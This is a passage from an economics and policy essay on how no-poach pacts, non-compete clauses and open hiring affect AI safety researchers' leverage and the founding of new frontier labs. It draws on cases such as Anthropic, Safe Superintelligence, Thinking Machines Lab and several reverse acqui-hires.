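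Influence over a lab's conduct is different because other people benefit from it. If a researcher insists on another month of safety tests, most of the gain goes to the public. High pay makes her more independent in one respect, since someone with $20 million in the bank can afford to resign without another job. But her savings won't let her carry on the work. To study how a frontier model behaves during training, she needs access that few organisations outside the labs have. DeepMind's paid non-compete clauses also keep researchers from their work for a while, and a researcher who has to sit out a year falls behind in her field.

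Junior and safety staff have more to lose than stars. Suppose a safety researcher is worth $2 million a year to her lab, $1.8 million to a rival and $300,000 to a non-profit. If she and her lab evenly split the difference between her value there and her value to the next-best employer, she earns $1.9 million under open hiring and $1.15 million under a pact. That is a cut of about 40%, compared with 22% for the researcher in the earlier example. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is realistic, because fewer investors will bid for someone whose job is to look for reasons to delay a product than for someone who can build one.

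Safety staff are also more likely to quarrel with their employers. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Balesni believes they were fired for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak said the reason he was given concerned his communication with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident with its AI agents. OpenAI denies that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts, and too little is public to decide between them. Their former colleagues have reason to wonder where they would work if they were fired too. If a no-hire agreement also covered dismissed staff, hardly any frontier lab would be open to them.

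### Does open bidding buy loyalty?

Open bidding may also weaken researchers' principles. Labs pay them largely in shares that vest over several years, so an employee receives the shares only if she stays. If she resigns in protest with $12 million in unvested shares, she loses that $12 million. When a rival makes her an offer, her lab may respond with more of these shares. Their value also depends on the lab's commercial success, which gives her a financial interest in fast releases she might otherwise oppose.

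In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and nearly all the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. He was back within days, and three board members who were focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024). Many employees stood to make a lot of money from a planned share sale that his dismissal had put in doubt. Some surely acted out of loyalty or because they thought the board was wrong. Whatever their motives, they used their freedom to change employers as leverage against the people whose job was to restrain the company.

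A pact would not remove this problem. Unvested shares would still tie researchers to their labs, and no rival in the pact could compensate them for what they gave up by leaving. By the formula, a researcher who wants to leave the industry, perhaps to speak freely, gives up $9 million a year under open hiring and $7 million under a pact, so open bidding makes her choice harder. One who wants to move to a lab she considers more responsible gives up $1 million under open hiring, but under a pact she cannot move there. Most of DeepMind's recent leavers went to direct rivals, so moves between labs are common, though many of them may have moved for money or better chips.

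Google's military contracts are a useful test of how much influence outside offers give researchers. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse. In April 2026, while rivals were bidding record sums for DeepMind's researchers, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". It did so despite a protest letter signed by more than 600 employees. According to Fortune (2026), DeepMind scientist Alex Turner wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

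Valuable outside offers therefore do not guarantee much influence. Nolan (2026) reports in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* that employees blame their weaker position on layoffs and cost-cutting across the technology industry. That would explain why most of Google's staff have less leverage, but not why its in-demand AI researchers could not stop the deal either. The government had also made refusal riskier for companies. When Anthropic turned down similar terms, the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Even the success of 2018 was limited, since Amazon and Microsoft took over the work.

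OpenAI and xAI accepted terms like Google's, leaving Anthropic as the only leading American lab that had refused. A researcher who objected to military use but wanted to stay at the frontier therefore had one obvious place to go. A pact that included Anthropic would have prevented her from moving there.

Resignations can put some pressure on a lab. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon deal, and Sofia Liguori left DeepMind over its military work and then published the lab's lifetime ban on criticism. Under a pact, researchers would give up more by resigning, so they would probably do it less often, although the public might take each resignation more seriously.

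### What could replace the freedom to move

A union could give researchers some leverage that doesn't depend on rival offers. A lab can usually cover for one person who leaves, but not for a thousand who stop work together. DeepMind's London staff are trying to form what would be the first union at a frontier lab. They want an independent ethics body and a right for each person to refuse projects on moral grounds. Their campaign includes "research strikes", in which people would stop working on products such as Gemini.

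In May 2026 Google declined to voluntarily recognise the two unions of DeepMind's UK staff for bargaining over pay, hours and holiday, and offered mediated talks instead, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). The talks did not satisfy the staff. On 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, a British government body, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. The ballot would cover about 1,000 people, and its result would bind the company. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarises the filing.

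Even if the unions win, they may not be able to bargain over the things that matter most to their members. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the union, reports that DeepMind's lawyers argue staff can negotiate over matters such as hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company takes. British law partly supports that argument. When the committee orders an employer to recognise a union, the union gains a right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and anything more needs the employer's agreement. A strong union might get that agreement, because a company that fears a strike will often discuss matters the law doesn't require it to discuss.

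In the United States, a union also needs protection from antitrust law. If researchers at several labs agreed not to work for less than a certain salary, they would be fixing a price, much as the labs would if they agreed on a maximum. Congress exempted ordinary union activity in 1914 and strengthened the exemption in 1932. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission stated that organising and bargaining are protected whether or not workers are classed as employees. Two commissioners dissented, and the law firm WSGR advises caution about relying on the statement, although the commission has not withdrawn it. Most frontier researchers are employees, so they don't need the statement. A bigger obstacle is that American labour law does not protect supervisors who organise, and many senior researchers run teams.

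American courts also protect some restraints that a union has accepted in collective bargaining, which is how professional sports leagues can cap what teams spend on players. A union of AI researchers could in principle accept a limit on hiring in return for, for example, a guaranteed share of computing power for safety work. The people harmed by the limit would then have a say in its terms. But such a bargain is unlikely soon, because only 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, according to official figures that Steinhorn cites.

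Whistleblower law generally protects people who report crimes, breaches of legal duties or serious dangers, and it protects them best when they go to a regulator. A California law signed in 2025 extends this protection to some frontier-lab staff who report a catastrophic risk to the authorities. But much of what worries researchers is legal, such as a rushed test or a military contract they dislike. Talking to an outside evaluator like METR might not be protected either. Even if a court compensates a researcher for unfair dismissal, it can't make another lab hire her.

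Labs could also add a right to speak to their contracts. Removing a ban on criticism would not be enough, because confidentiality rules can silence people nearly as well. In June 2024 current and former lab employees published a letter calling for more freedom to warn about risks. One of its organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo, made only one specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denies this. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that confidentiality agreements may have kept the group from saying more. Outsiders could not tell whether that was so or whether the group had little more to reveal.

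A useful clause would therefore specify who may receive confidential information from a researcher, such as a regulator or an approved evaluator, and which kinds of risk justify disclosure. It would also protect her vested shares if she disclosed the information in good faith. Labs have a legitimate interest in keeping their training methods secret, and such a clause would mostly preserve that secrecy.

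None of these measures would let a researcher continue her work at a better lab, but together they could preserve much of her ability to object. Staff would have a better chance of winning them before a pact, which would take away some of their leverage. The organisers at DeepMind already feel a similar urgency for a different reason. They told Steinhorn that they want a union before the company can claim that AI could replace them.

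## How restraints on leaving keep new labs from forming

A researcher who can't get what she wants from any existing lab can start her own. Anthropic began this way in 2021, Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop in 2026. A restraint keeps such labs from forming only if it stops the founders or the colleagues they want to bring with them. Non-compete clauses can do that, but an ordinary no-poach agreement between the big labs mostly can't, and it may even help a new lab hire.

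### Why new labs need people from established ones

Spin-outs, companies founded by people who leave an established one in the same field, usually do better than other new firms. Starr, Balasubramanian and Sakakibara (2014), in *Enforcing Covenants Not to Compete*, think this is probably because of what the founders learned from their previous employers. In frontier AI, that knowledge is especially hard to get elsewhere. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, conclude that a new lab has to hire at least some of its staff from the leaders. They expect most of these people to want a large raise to join a company that is behind.

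A non-compete clause delays both a founder who leaves an AI lab and her first hires, since the colleagues she wants have probably signed the same contract. If the clause lasts a year and her colleagues resign only when she has an office and money to pay them, the new lab may not have its core team until two years after she left. Their employer can use that time to persuade them to stay.

Non-compete clauses also make a new lab a riskier place to work. Starr and colleagues point out that people join an uncertain venture more readily if they could easily find another job after it failed. A researcher who leaves a safe job for a start-up that also binds her with a non-compete could be shut out of her field if the start-up runs out of money.

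A clause can have these effects even if no court would uphold it. When the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a nationwide ban on non-compete clauses, a technology start-up told it that a large firm had sued over the start-up's attempt to hire one of the firm's retired executives. The start-up believed the clause was unenforceable, but fighting the case would have cost up to $200,000, so it settled. It has since turned away many other candidates to avoid being sued again. The FTC (2024) recounts this in the review of evidence published with its final rule, which courts then blocked. A lab with a billion dollars can afford the lawyers, but a year's delay could still do it serious harm.

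### How the leaders gain when rivals' costs rise

A company can try to drive out competitors by selling below cost. It loses money immediately in the hope of higher profits later, and a large company loses more because it sells more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) analysed the cheaper strategy of raising competitors' costs. Rivals with higher costs produce less, so the company can raise its price or take a larger share of the market straight away, even if no rival goes out of business.

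In their model, one large firm competes with many small ones. Suppose the large firm can raise the small firms' cost of making each extra unit by $10, at a cost to itself of $2 a unit. If customers would buy the same amount at any price, the price rises by the full $10, and the large firm makes $8 more on every unit. If customers are more sensitive to price, the price may rise by only $5, but the large firm still makes $3 more on every unit. The strategy pays as long as the price rises by more than the large firm's average cost does.

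The economist Oliver Williamson studied an American mining case in which an industry-wide wage contract raised every firm's costs. The contract hurt small firms more because they relied more on labour, while the dominant firms relied more on machinery. The dominant firms could therefore come out ahead even though they also paid higher wages.

An exit restraint on AI researchers would similarly burden new labs more than established ones. Suppose that hiring an experienced researcher from another lab costs an extra $1 million because the new employer has to buy out her non-compete clause. An established lab with 1,000 researchers that hires 50 such people a year pays an extra $50 million, or $50,000 per researcher on its staff. A new lab that needs 50 of them to get started also pays an extra $50 million, but that is $1 million per researcher. The established lab already has most of the people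 it needs, and the restraint helps it keep them.

A lab that imposed exit restraints alone would have trouble recruiting, because researchers would prefer employers that let them leave. Its rivals would benefit from the restraints without that trouble, since a start-up founded by the lab's former staff would compete with them too. Labs that wanted to keep out newcomers would therefore have good reason to adopt exit restraints together.

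The model fits AI only roughly, because several large labs compete and sell somewhat different products. But it explains why incumbents might accept a restraint that made their own hiring more expensive.

### Why a no-poach agreement may help a new lab

A no-poach agreement among incumbents has almost the opposite effect on a newcomer's costs, because it lowers researchers' pay and leaves the new lab free to bid for them. If every established lab signed, start-ups would be the only outside employers in the field that could make researchers an offer.

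In the earlier example, a researcher earned $9 million a year with open hiring and $7 million under a pact, and a start-up would have paid her $4 million. The pact therefore reduces the pay she would lose by joining the start-up from $5 million a year to $3 million. If she is willing to give up to $4 million a year for the independence of a small lab, she would leave under the pact but not under open hiring.

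However, she is still worth $10 million to her lab, which could keep her by raising her pay to a little over $8 million. The start-up benefits from the agreement only if the lab doesn't make this counteroffer. OpenAI made such counteroffers in 2025 to keep researchers from leaving for Safe Superintelligence. A lab that always makes them removes most of the advantage that a no-poach agreement gives newcomers.

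Matching an outside offer is expensive if other employees have to get raises too, as happened at Google when Facebook was hiring away its engineers. A lab may also learn of an offer too late to match it, or the researcher may want to run her own project and be unwilling to stay for any salary.

If the signatories match the newcomers' offers, they lose the savings on pay, and if they don't, they lose people to new labs and the field grows. A no-poach agreement can therefore keep both pay low and the field small only if newcomers have too little money to bid, but some AI start-ups have raised billions. An exit restraint avoids this problem because it binds the researcher whoever makes the offer.

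Unless the agreement covers former employees too, a researcher at Lab A could join a start-up for a few months and then move to Lab B. The agreement also leaves the incumbents free to hire from start-ups, and they would have more reason to do so if they could no longer hire from each other.

### What non-compete clauses have done to new firms

Nobody has measured how restraints on leaving affect the founding of frontier labs, because there are too few labs to study. But economists can compare what happened to new firms across American states, because the states differ in how readily their courts enforce non-compete clauses, and before and after some states changed their rules.

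Samila and Sorenson (2011), in *Noncompete Covenants*, measured how many more firms appeared in American metropolitan areas from 1993 to 2002 when the local supply of venture capital increased. Money also flows to places where people are already starting companies, so a simple comparison could confuse cause and effect. To avoid this, they used changes in venture capital caused by endowments' investment returns, which affect how much money is available but have little to do with how many good business ideas a particular city has. By the FTC's calculation from their results, the same increase in venture capital raised the number of new firms by 2.3% where noncompete clauses were unenforceable and by 0.8% where courts enforced them.

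This finding is relevant to AI, where investors have plenty of money but few people know how to use it. The study's weakness is that it compares different states. California refuses to enforce the clauses, but it also has Stanford, Silicon Valley and a long tradition of leaving one technology company to start another. The study's method deals with the supply of money but can't fully remove such differences.

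Starr and colleagues reduced this problem by using law firms as a comparison group. Legal ethics rules prevent law firms in every state from binding their lawyers with non-compete clauses. If states with strict enforcement were simply bad places to start a company, new law firms there should suffer too. The study covered 5.5 million new firms in 30 states from 1990 to 2008. It compared spin-outs in the same industry as the founder's old employer with other new firms, and checked whether the gap varied with enforcement more outside the legal industry than within it.

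According to the FTC's reading, an increase in noncompete enforceability of one standard deviation, a typical difference between states, reduced the rate of same-industry spin-outs by 0.13 percentage points, or about a third of the average rate of 0.4%. This is the most relevant result here for AI labs, since a company like Anthropic is this kind of spin-out. But law firms are an odd comparison for technology companies, and the study still relies on differences between states, so this estimate is probably less reliable than the smaller ones from changes in the law.

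The best known of those estimates comes from Jeffers (2024), *The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship*. She used the career histories of LinkedIn members to study what happened after states made the clauses easier or harder to enforce. The changes described in her 2018 draft were seven state supreme court rulings and one new law in Georgia. The rulings are more likely to have caused what followed because judges are harder to lobby than legislators, and because departure rates in the affected states had not been moving differently from those elsewhere beforehand.

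In the draft, stronger enforcement reduced departures from the average company by 8% and moves from knowledge-intensive companies to newly founded businesses by 9%. The number of new firms in technology and similar sectors fell by 17% in the draft but only 7% in the published version, according to the FTC. Such a large revision suggests that the size of the effect depends a good deal on choices in the analysis. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei also used changes in state law in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023). The FTC reports that they found a 3.2% fall in new high-tech establishments after an average increase in enforceability.

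Some evidence suggests that non-compete clauses do not keep new firms from forming. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it reformed its antitrust law. Gerald Carlino, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, found little sign that this reduced the entry of new firms, according to *Enforcing Noncompetes Creates Startup Jobs, Study Concludes* (Today's General Counsel, 2023). He estimated that the rate of job creation at start-ups rose by 7.8%. The FTC gave his study little weight because Michigan changed other antitrust rules at the same time, so the effect of the clauses cannot be isolated. This criticism is fair, though the FTC was also defending its own rule.

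Judging by these studies, enforcing non-compete clauses probably reduces the number of new firms. This effect is most likely for firms that compete with a founder's old employer. The studies give only a rough idea of its size, and most of them measure the effects of modest changes, such as a ruling that lets judges repair a badly drafted clause. The effect could be much larger if every frontier lab suddenly imposed an enforceable one-year non-compete.

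### What established firms gain

Restraints on leaving may also favor large businesses over small ones. Florida made non-compete clauses easier to enforce in 1996, and Kang and Fleming compared the state with others in *Non-competes, Business Dynamism, and Concentration* (2020). By the FTC's account of their figures, large businesses entered Florida 8.5% more often after the change and small ones 5.6% less often. Employment at large businesses rose by 15.8% while employment at small ones hardly changed, and business in the state became more concentrated.

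The study covers one change in one state, and its count of arrivals includes existing companies that opened a branch in Florida, so it doesn't directly measure the founding of new ones. Some of the large firms may have moved there from states with weaker enforcement, in which case those states lost the firms Florida gained. But the results fit the theory that a restraint on leaving hurts small firms more than large ones.

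Florida has since gone much further. In 2025 its legislature passed a bill allowing non-compete clauses of up to four years, according to The Irish Times' *Running the work rule over scourge of the non-compete clause* (2025), and the bill later became law. An AI researcher who began a four-year ban in December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, would be barred from working for a competitor until December 2026.

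Restraints on leaving may also encourage useful investment by established firms. In Jeffers's published results, companies that rely heavily on skilled staff invested more in buildings and equipment when it was harder for those staff to leave. In the draft, the increase was $8,000 to $10,000 a year for every $100,000 of existing capital. Her explanation is that expensive computers are a better investment if the people who can program them are likely to stay. She calculated that listed companies invested about $2 million more for every new firm that failed to appear. She based this figure on the draft's estimate that entry fell by 17%. With the published estimate of 7%, the figure would more than double if the investment estimate stayed the same.

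This is evidence for the hold-up argument that employers make. Johnson and colleagues likewise found that firms spent more on research and development when the clauses were easier to enforce. But inventors also changed jobs less and patents fell, which they show was a real loss of innovation. Reinmuth and Rockall's *Innovation through Inventor Mobility* (2023) found a similar loss, largest for the most novel patents and the most innovative firms. So the extra spending apparently did not make up for the ideas that people could no longer carry from one employer to another.

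A frontier lab that invested more in equipment would mainly buy more chips. That should trouble anyone who supports a restraint because it might slow AI down, although having fewer new ideas would tend to slow AI.

Defenders of non-compete clauses also argue that they screen out weak start-ups, because when leaving is hard, only founders with very good ideas or rich backers will do it. *Screening Spinouts* (Starr and colleagues, 2018) found some support for this. In states that enforce non-competes more strictly, the same-industry spin-outs that did appear tended to start larger than other new firms and to stay larger. An earlier draft of the study found that they were also slightly more likely to survive their first year, and that their founders had earned more in their previous jobs.

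These advantages are small and relative. The FTC points out that other new firms started with 1.4% fewer employees where enforcement was stricter, while same-industry spin-outs started with 0.3% fewer. So the spin-outs were a little smaller than they would have been under weaker enforcement, and looked strong only in comparison with other start-ups, whose shortfall was larger. Seven years after founding, the shortfalls were 0.7% and 1.5%. These figures are not good evidence that restraints produce fewer but better new companies.

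Even if screening works, it may select for the best-financed AI labs, and there is no reason to expect those to be the most careful. A famous scientist with a billion dollars can wait out a non-compete clause or pay to settle a lawsuit, while a less famous group with an unusual approach to safety might give up.

### Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research until the end of 2020, founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several former colleagues. Few people knew as much about building large language models as this group. It included Tom Brown, who had led the engineering of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had worked out how such models improve with more data and computing power.

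A no-poach agreement between OpenAI and DeepMind in 2020 would not have prevented Anthropic's founding, because the founders were not going to work for DeepMind. It might have slowed Anthropic's later growth if Anthropic had joined, since it has hired many of its researchers from those two labs. But a young company that gains so much from hiring from other labs has no reason to join.

A one-year non-compete clause would have mattered more, but OpenAI is in California and couldn't have enforced one. If it could have, Anthropic would have started in 2022, and OpenAI would have had a year to talk some of the group into staying. The founders' knowledge was rare enough that the company would probably still have found investors, but it would have had much less time to build its own model before ChatGPT set off a rush for chips and staff.

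Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy the month after he left OpenAI. The company soon raised $1 billion, though it had no product and did not plan to have one for some time. Investors were evidently paying for Sutskever and the people he could attract, so a contract clause barring him from working in the field would have kept them from investing.

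Safe Superintelligence's difficulties came later, when OpenAI made its counteroffers and Meta hired Gross. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had still not released a model by January 2026, and describes similar trouble at other new labs, including Murati's Thinking Machines Lab. These companies can offer shares that might become very valuable, but they can't give many people the cash that Google, Meta or OpenAI can. An explanation of why so few new labs reach the frontier therefore needs to cover what happens after the founders leave, as well as whether they can leave.

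Some competitors don't need the leaders' staff. Kahn and Goldman note that the Chinese start-ups DeepSeek and Moonshot have built models competitive with those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google with researchers from a different pool. A restraint among American labs wouldn't bind these companies or deprive them of many recruits. This weakens the claim that a pact would keep the field small, unless "the field" means only companies in the United States and Britain.

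### Chips and automated research

New labs also need computing power, and its cost may now be the higher barrier. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train. In 2023 they judged that such sums would not deter newcomers for long, but that the cost of much larger models would. The leading companies have since greatly increased their spending. Safe Superintelligence's $1 billion would have covered about six days of Meta's planned infrastructure spending for 2025.

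Even with enough money, a new lab may not be able to get the chips it needs. According to Kahn and Goldman, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, gives the established labs priority because they buy so many, and Google designs its own. A new lab has no customers to serve, so it can use nearly all its chips for research, but it may still have too few to find out whether its ideas work at full scale.

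Researchers still matter to a new lab's chances. Vipra and Korinek observe that skilled engineers make training more efficient, so a lab needs fewer chips. A well-known founder also attracts the investors who pay for those chips. A company could make up for a shortage of either chips or experienced people by using the other well, but it would struggle if it lacked both. An exit restraint therefore harms newcomers more when chips are scarce, unless chips are so expensive that no start-up could compete anyway.

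AI systems that do research may change this balance. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The daily amount of code contributed per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

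The figure for research is a better guide to the value of researchers than the figure for code. Someone still has to decide which experiment to run, and a person who directs dozens of AI agents can do more for a lab, or for its competitor, than she could when she wrote every line herself. Anthropic estimated that people still led about three-quarters of the research in August. A restraint that kept them from leaving would therefore still protect the company's lead, and a year away would leave a researcher's knowledge more out of date than it would have when the field moved more slowly.

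Automation could help new labs if they can buy it. If engineers each produce 45 times as much code as they did in 2024, 20 of them contribute as much as 900 did then. A founder might then need only a handful of colleagues where Anthropic needed dozens, so an exit restraint that kept most of her first hires from joining would do less harm. But she would depend on a competitor for her AI researchers, and that competitor would decide what to sell, at what price and for what purposes. She would also need chips to run the experiments those AI researchers proposed.

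The leading labs have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they can use those stronger models first to develop the next one. Vipra and Korinek expected that if AI systems learned to improve themselves, incumbents able to invest even more in advance would gain lasting advantages. If Claude's share of the research keeps rising at roughly this year's rate, departing researchers will take a shrinking share of a lab's abilities with them. A lab could then keep newcomers out by reserving its best model for its own use, even if all its employees were free to leave.

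## When open hiring also protects the leaders

A rich company can use free hiring to weaken a new competitor by taking the people who make it a threat. This is a problem for opponents of restraint, who assume that free hiring keeps the field open. Since 2024, large companies have hired founders away from at least eight AI start-ups. Some of those start-ups are still in business, but few now compete with the company that took their founders.

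### Why an incumbent can outbid a start-up for its own founders

Suppose an established lab wants to hire a start-up's founding team, whose work would add $200 million to the lab's profits. If the team stays, the start-up has a 20% chance of becoming a strong competitor, which would cost the lab $5 billion. If the team leaves, the chance falls to 5%. Hiring the team therefore saves the lab 15% of $5 billion on average, or $750 million. Adding the $200 million from the team's work, the lab could justify paying up to $950 million.

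The start-up can't match this. Success would be worth perhaps $2 billion to its owners. That is less than the established lab would lose, because competition lowers prices and customers keep the difference. Keeping the team is therefore worth 15% of that to the owners, or $300 million. The team would do more valuable work at the start-up, but the established lab can still outbid the start-up. Economists use similar reasoning to explain why a monopolist might buy a patent just to keep it from a newcomer.

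This motive is weaker when several labs share the lead. If four labs would split the $5 billion loss equally, each would save about $190 million by hiring the team and could pay about $390 million. If ten would split it, each could pay only $275 million, and the start-up could keep its founders. Every lab would prefer that another paid to remove the threat. These buy-outs are therefore most likely where one company dominates, and a pact that kept the field small would make them more attractive.

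### Thinking Machines Lab

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, staffed Thinking Machines Lab largely with people from OpenAI. Investors put almost $2 billion into the company in mid-2025, according to Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025). The deal valued it at $10 billion before the investment and about $12 billion after. Kahn and Goldman describe the deal as the largest seed round (a start-up's first big fundraising) in Silicon Valley's history.

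After failing to buy the company, Meta approached one of its co-founders, Andrew Tulloch, reportedly with an offer of up to $1.5 billion over six years, according to The Decoder's *Mark Zuckerberg still seeks AI talent as Meta hires Andrew Tulloch*. Meta called that figure "ridiculous". If it was accurate, the offer was worth up to an eighth of the company's value. Tulloch refused at first but joined Meta in October 2025, on terms that neither side disclosed.

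Thinking Machines was by then discussing a new investment at a valuation of about $50 billion. On 14 January 2026, Murati announced that the company had parted ways with Barret Zoph, a co-founder and its chief technology officer. About an hour later, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph. It had also hired Luke Metz, another co-founder, and Sam Schoenholz, an early researcher. At least one more researcher soon followed them to OpenAI.

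The two companies explained Zoph's exit differently. Murati told her staff that she had fired him for "unethical conduct", according to a person with knowledge of the situation who spoke to The Information. Simo told OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was thinking of leaving, that Murati fired him on Wednesday, and that OpenAI did not share her concerns about him. Simo also wrote that the hires had been "in the works for several weeks", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026). Both women could be right about the order of events, but they disagree about Zoph's conduct, and neither company has published anything that would let an outsider judge it.

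Contrary Research's *Thinking Machines Lab*, a profile written for investors, describes an earlier argument in which the three men, unhappy with the company's direction, proposed that Zoph have the final say on technical decisions. Murati replied that she was unhappy with his recent productivity. According to the profile, the three had already been talking to OpenAI and Meta about moving together. If so, OpenAI did not need to lure them away, because they already wanted to leave.

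There is a little evidence that OpenAI also meant to damage the start-up. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that Simo saw a chance to hobble its fundraising. But this was one anonymous person's guess about Simo's motives, and the same person said the departures had more to do with money. Kahn and Goldman also point out that the three would report to Simo rather than to OpenAI's head of research. This may mean that OpenAI was not mainly after their research, or that the three wanted to build products.

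Whatever OpenAI intended, the departures came at a bad time for Thinking Machines Lab. Several investors told The Information that the news had surprised them, and the fundraising failed. By September the company was in talks to raise money again, at a valuation of at least $40 billion, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Forkast sees the departures as a sign of turbulence that hurt the company's credibility, though it says a cooler market may also explain the lower valuation.

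The lower valuation did limited harm. To raise $5 billion, the owners give up about 11% of the company at a valuation of $40 billion, instead of about 9% at $50 billion. The delay probably did more harm, because Thinking Machines spent most of 2026 without the new money while its larger competitors were spending tens of billions of dollars on chips.

In July 2026 the company released its first model, Inkling, a large open-weight model that anyone can download and adapt. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company built it for firms to fine-tune and admitted it was not the best available. A second model, Inkling 2 Small, followed on 5 November, according to Sacra's *Thinking Machines*. The company also sells Tinker, a service for adapting models to customers' needs. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко) reported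 in November that a third of the team had left, some for Meta. A few days later the company was close to securing $5 billion, according to Realiteti's *Mira Murati drejt një tjetër suksesi* (2026).

Thinking Machines survived, and its valuation has more than tripled since 2025, but it is not yet a frontier lab. Nobody can know whether it would have become one with its original team. New labs often take longer than their founders hope, even when nobody leaves.

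The companies that hired Thinking Machines Lab's co-founders did not keep them for long. Zoph left OpenAI in June after five months, according to WinBuzzer's *Barret Zoph Leaves OpenAI Again After Five-Month Return* (2026), and 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026) reports that he went to Google. Metz moved to Meta in August, according to The Next Web's *Meta hired Luke Metz seven months after OpenAI hired him back*. Tulloch resigned from Meta in September, after waiting for it to launch its new models and its assistant, Muse, according to Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026). If OpenAI wanted years of work from Zoph and Metz, it got little for its money. A few months would have been enough to disrupt a competitor's fundraising, but people with many good offers might also be expected to leave quickly.

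Thinking Machines has benefited from open hiring too. Murati could not have assembled her first team from OpenAI's staff without it. In May 2026 The Information reported that more than 50 people had recently left SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and that Thinking Machines was one of the companies hiring them.

### Four reverse acqui-hires

Meta and OpenAI paid the people they hired from Thinking Machines but paid the company nothing. In a reverse acqui-hire, the large firm also pays the start-up, usually for a licence to its technology. The table draws mainly on a letter from three US senators, published by Senator Warren's office (2026).

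| Deal | Who moved | Price | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | Chief executive Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff | About $650 million, for access to Inflection's models | A smaller company that sells AI to businesses |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | Chief executive Alexandr Wang and other leading staff | More than $14 billion, for 49% of the company | A company that lost many customers and cut 200 jobs |
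| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | Chief executive Varun Mohan, co-founder Douglas Chen and research staff | $2.4 billion, including a non-exclusive licence | The product and remaining staff, which Cognition, another AI coding company, bought that month |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | Founder Jonathan Ross, president Sunny Madra and other staff | About $20 billion, for a non-exclusive licence | A company that runs a cloud service under a new chief executive |

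Only Inflection was trying to build general models like those of the frontier labs. Windsurf made a coding assistant, Scale AI prepares the data that labs use for training, and Groq designed chips for inference, which is running trained models. So the deals are weaker evidence about new frontier labs than their number suggests.

Nvidia's deal with Groq fits the buy-out theory best. Nvidia dominates the market for training chips, so it would bear most of the loss if a new chip designer succeeded. The inference market is also growing, and the senators cite a McKinsey forecast that inference will account for more than half of AI computing by 2030. The licence is non-exclusive, so other companies can in principle use Groq's designs, but the people best able to improve them now work for Nvidia.

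Nvidia has treated Thinking Machines very differently. In September, Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* that Nvidia was in talks to supply about half of the $5 billion to $6 billion the lab wanted. A new AI lab buys chips and does not compete with Nvidia, so Nvidia gains if the lab succeeds. This suggests that a new lab may find a powerful ally in a company that dominates another part of the industry.

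Meta probably didn't intend to damage Scale AI. Google, Scale's largest customer, and many others left because they now saw Scale as part of a competitor. Scale also ended its work with 500 contractors, and five months later it was cutting pay. One investor compared it to a "gutted fish". Meta owned 49% of Scale, so it bore much of the loss, though this may have been partly offset by its rivals having to find another supplier.

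Google had another reason to want Windsurf's team, because OpenAI had been trying to buy the company. When several incumbents want the same people, each may pay extra to keep them from joining a rival. The start-up's owners then get a better price, but the start-up still loses its founders.

### What the antitrust agencies have done

American companies have to report large mergers and acquisitions to the government before completing them, so that the FTC and the Justice Department can try to block any that would harm competition. They usually don't have to report hiring another company's staff and taking a non-exclusive licence to its technology. In a letter dated 4 February 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden called the Scale AI, Windsurf and Groq deals de facto mergers. They cited a federal rule under which the agencies should ignore any device used to avoid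 reporting and look at the substance of the deal.

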